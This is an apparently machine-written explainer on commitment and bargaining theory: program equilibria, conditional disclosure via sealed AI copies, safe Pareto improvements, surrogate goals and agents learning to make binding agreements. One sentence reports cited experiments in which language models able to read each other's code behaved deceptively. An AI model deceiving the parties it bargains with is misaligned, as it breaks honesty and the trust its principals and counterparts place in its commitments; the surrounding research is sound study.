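These tests give different answers for some committed offers. Suppose the boat's owner would be glad to get $9,000 but has bound himself to take no less than $11,000. Turning down $9,000 would go against his own interests at that moment, so his demand is a threat under Schelling's test. It is an offer under the other test, because the buyer can still walk away unharmed. Schelling acknowledged that threats and offers can be close, noting that a commercial offer is itself backed by a threat of "no sale".

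An agent that refused every committed demand would avoid some exploitation, but it would also turn away a buyer whose board really had set a limit of $16,000. An agent that judged deals only against never having met the other party would accept very unequal ones. It can also be unclear which comparison to use. If a supplier carried out a threat to stop deliveries, a factory would be worse off than last month, but perhaps no worse off than if the two firms had never done business. If each side chooses the comparison that favours it, both may think they are resisting a threat.

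### Commitments that depend on the other side

A conditional commitment can reward restraint as well as punish aggression. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Nigel Howard first studied such commitments in the prisoner's dilemma in 1971, but he let only one player at a time respond to the other. Neither player can decide if each waits for the other to decide first.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz offered a solution in 2004, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe and develop. Each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. Consider this prisoner's dilemma:

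| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −3, B: 0 |
| **A defects** | A: 0, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If B submits the same text, both cooperate and B loses 1. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B loses at least 2. The same is true for A, so neither gains by changing its program. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

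In 2010, Kalai and colleagues extended this idea from programs to conditional commitments in general, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) explain in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Such commitments can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself.

This range of outcomes is too wide to settle a bargaining dispute. In the earlier game of dividing 10, it includes both the equal split and an 8–2 split. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every equilibrium of the ordinary game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when programs play, however much they can see of each other. A program that always demands 8 and one that always accepts 2 are therefore still in equilibrium.

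Suppose A's program stays flexible if B's does, and otherwise commits to demanding 8. If B reads this before choosing, B gets 5 by staying flexible and nothing by committing. But if B has already committed to 8, A's program leaves both with nothing, when A could have had 2 by staying flexible. So if B expects to win by committing first, it has a reason not to wait and read A's program.

Tennenholtz's programs are also brittle, because a single extra space in B's text would make A's program defect. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run each other, so the exact wording doesn't matter. In a version that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, a program cooperates with a small probability without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. If the probability is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after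 20 steps on average, but an opponent who always defects can exploit the program 5% of the time.

All of this assumes that a party's agent runs the code the party shows. Even agents that can read each other's programs may not cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models with this ability behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

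### Revealing a secret on conditions

Code may not reveal how strong a party is or how much it has to lose, and wars can start because each side has reasons to hide such facts. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B would have a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, and A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's army is strong.

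A strong B expects 60 from a war and refuses anything less, while a weak B would accept 20. A does best by offering 20, which gives it an average of 68 but leads to war one time in five. Offering 60 would always keep the peace but leave A with only 40.

A strong B could invite inspectors to confirm its strength. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, however, the inspectors would also discover a weak point that A could attack by surprise, so B keeps them out. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that B use a program that reveals its secrets only if A's program is committed to the agreed settlement. A has a reason to agree, because paying 60 only to a strong B would raise A's average to 72. But if A had already bound itself to offer no more than 20, the information would come too late.

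B must be unable to fake its strength, and each side must be able to check that the other's program controls what it does. But reading B's program might reveal the secret, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed computer, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what their programs allowed. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the computer would delete its contents. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the necessary transparency and power to commit.

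### Making a clash less harmful

Parties that each expect to win may reject any fixed settlement. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different kind of agreement, called a safe Pareto improvement. The parties change how the agents acting for them play, so that neither side does worse than it would have in the original contest, however that contest would have ended. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two parties who, instead of fighting over territory, could tell their agents to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting it as war would have.

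The parties may disagree about those chances. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to avoid the problem in a version of chicken. The players still choose whether to dare or swerve, but they first make a binding agreement that changes the consequences:

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
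|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra payoff comes from a third move available to Player 2, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it without an agreement. Under the agreement, Player 2 makes this move unless both players dare, and Player 1 hands over part of the 8. If both dare, a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

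The lottery keeps some danger so that daring does not become more attractive. In both versions, a player should dare only if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six, so the players have no new reason to be tougher or softer.

A player who is certain of winning can accept this agreement, because he still gets 5 if he wins. He would reject a coin toss between the two one-sided outcomes, which is worth only 3 on average. A player gains from the agreement only if he has some doubt about winning. If he thinks the other player is 5% likely to dare, it raises his expected payoff from 4.3 to 4.65. Even a player who has already committed himself to daring can join if he can transfer the commitment to the new game.

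Both players must sign, and each must be sure that the other will make the agreed move and payment. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments people can verify afterwards, which may be easier than proving everything beforehand.

In the same game without the third move, every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6, so there is nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players promise an outsider never to crash and to pay him 24 if both choose to dare. That payment would leave them as badly off as a crash. If the outsider thinks each player will dare one time in six, he should be willing to pay up to two-thirds of a point for this promise. The players divide his payment and keep it whatever happens.

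If several safe improvements exist, the players have to bargain over which to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements available more often, but also tended to make it harder to choose between them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve that problem by having programs renegotiate after a clash. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners. The first time slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. The owners could each add a clause to their assistant's program that selects the third slot after such a clash, provided both programs contain the clause. An owner whose assistant bargained hard could still get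 his favourite slot if the other assistant yielded.

They prove that a player loses nothing by adding such a clause if it is certain that nobody will punish the player for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each player can guarantee itself at least its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, which is 1 in this example.

That assumption may fail when people know about the clause beforehand. An owner who expects a clash to end in the third slot gets 1 whether she yields or insists, so she loses nothing by insisting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement avoids this problem by keeping a clash worse than yielding.

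### Giving threateners a harmless target

One party may be able to make threats less harmful without the other's consent. Tobias Baumann suggested doing this with surrogate goals in a 2017 essay, which *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) cites. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent has only so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent's owner values.

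Suppose a shop's AI agent treats burning down an empty shed as just as bad as burning down the shop. An extortionist can then demand the same payment by threatening the shed. If the agent refuses and he carries out the threat, the owner loses only the shed.

The extortionist must be able to verify that the agent would pay as much to save the shed as to save the shop. He then has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, because he can expect the same payment. But if burning a shed is less risky than burning a shop, more people may try extortion, and the owner could end up paying more often. A surrogate goal also does not help against someone who has already committed himself to burning the shop.

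### Agents that learn to make agreements

The methods described so far mostly require someone to write suitable rules in advance. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), self-interested agents instead learn by trial and error to make agreements. In each round, every agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to accept the joint plan. If all accept, the simulation forces them to carry it out. If anyone refuses, they all act freely. The agents don't have to reveal their code.

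In the prisoner's dilemma shown above, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, while agents trained without such agreements learned to defect. In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1. Agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to take turns, so both gained over time. The method also worked in groups of up to 10 agents, where each could profit by letting others pay into a shared fund. When training penalised proposals that harmed any member, the agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans.

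An agent trained this way should also cope with a partner who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. It rejects the partner's proposal and defects too, which limits its loss to 2.

This defence works because defecting is the best reply to a defector. In chicken, however, the best reply to someone certain to dare is to swerve. A self-interested agent could refuse to sign the unfair plan, but it would still do better to swerve than to crash, so a partner that had committed first would win anyway.
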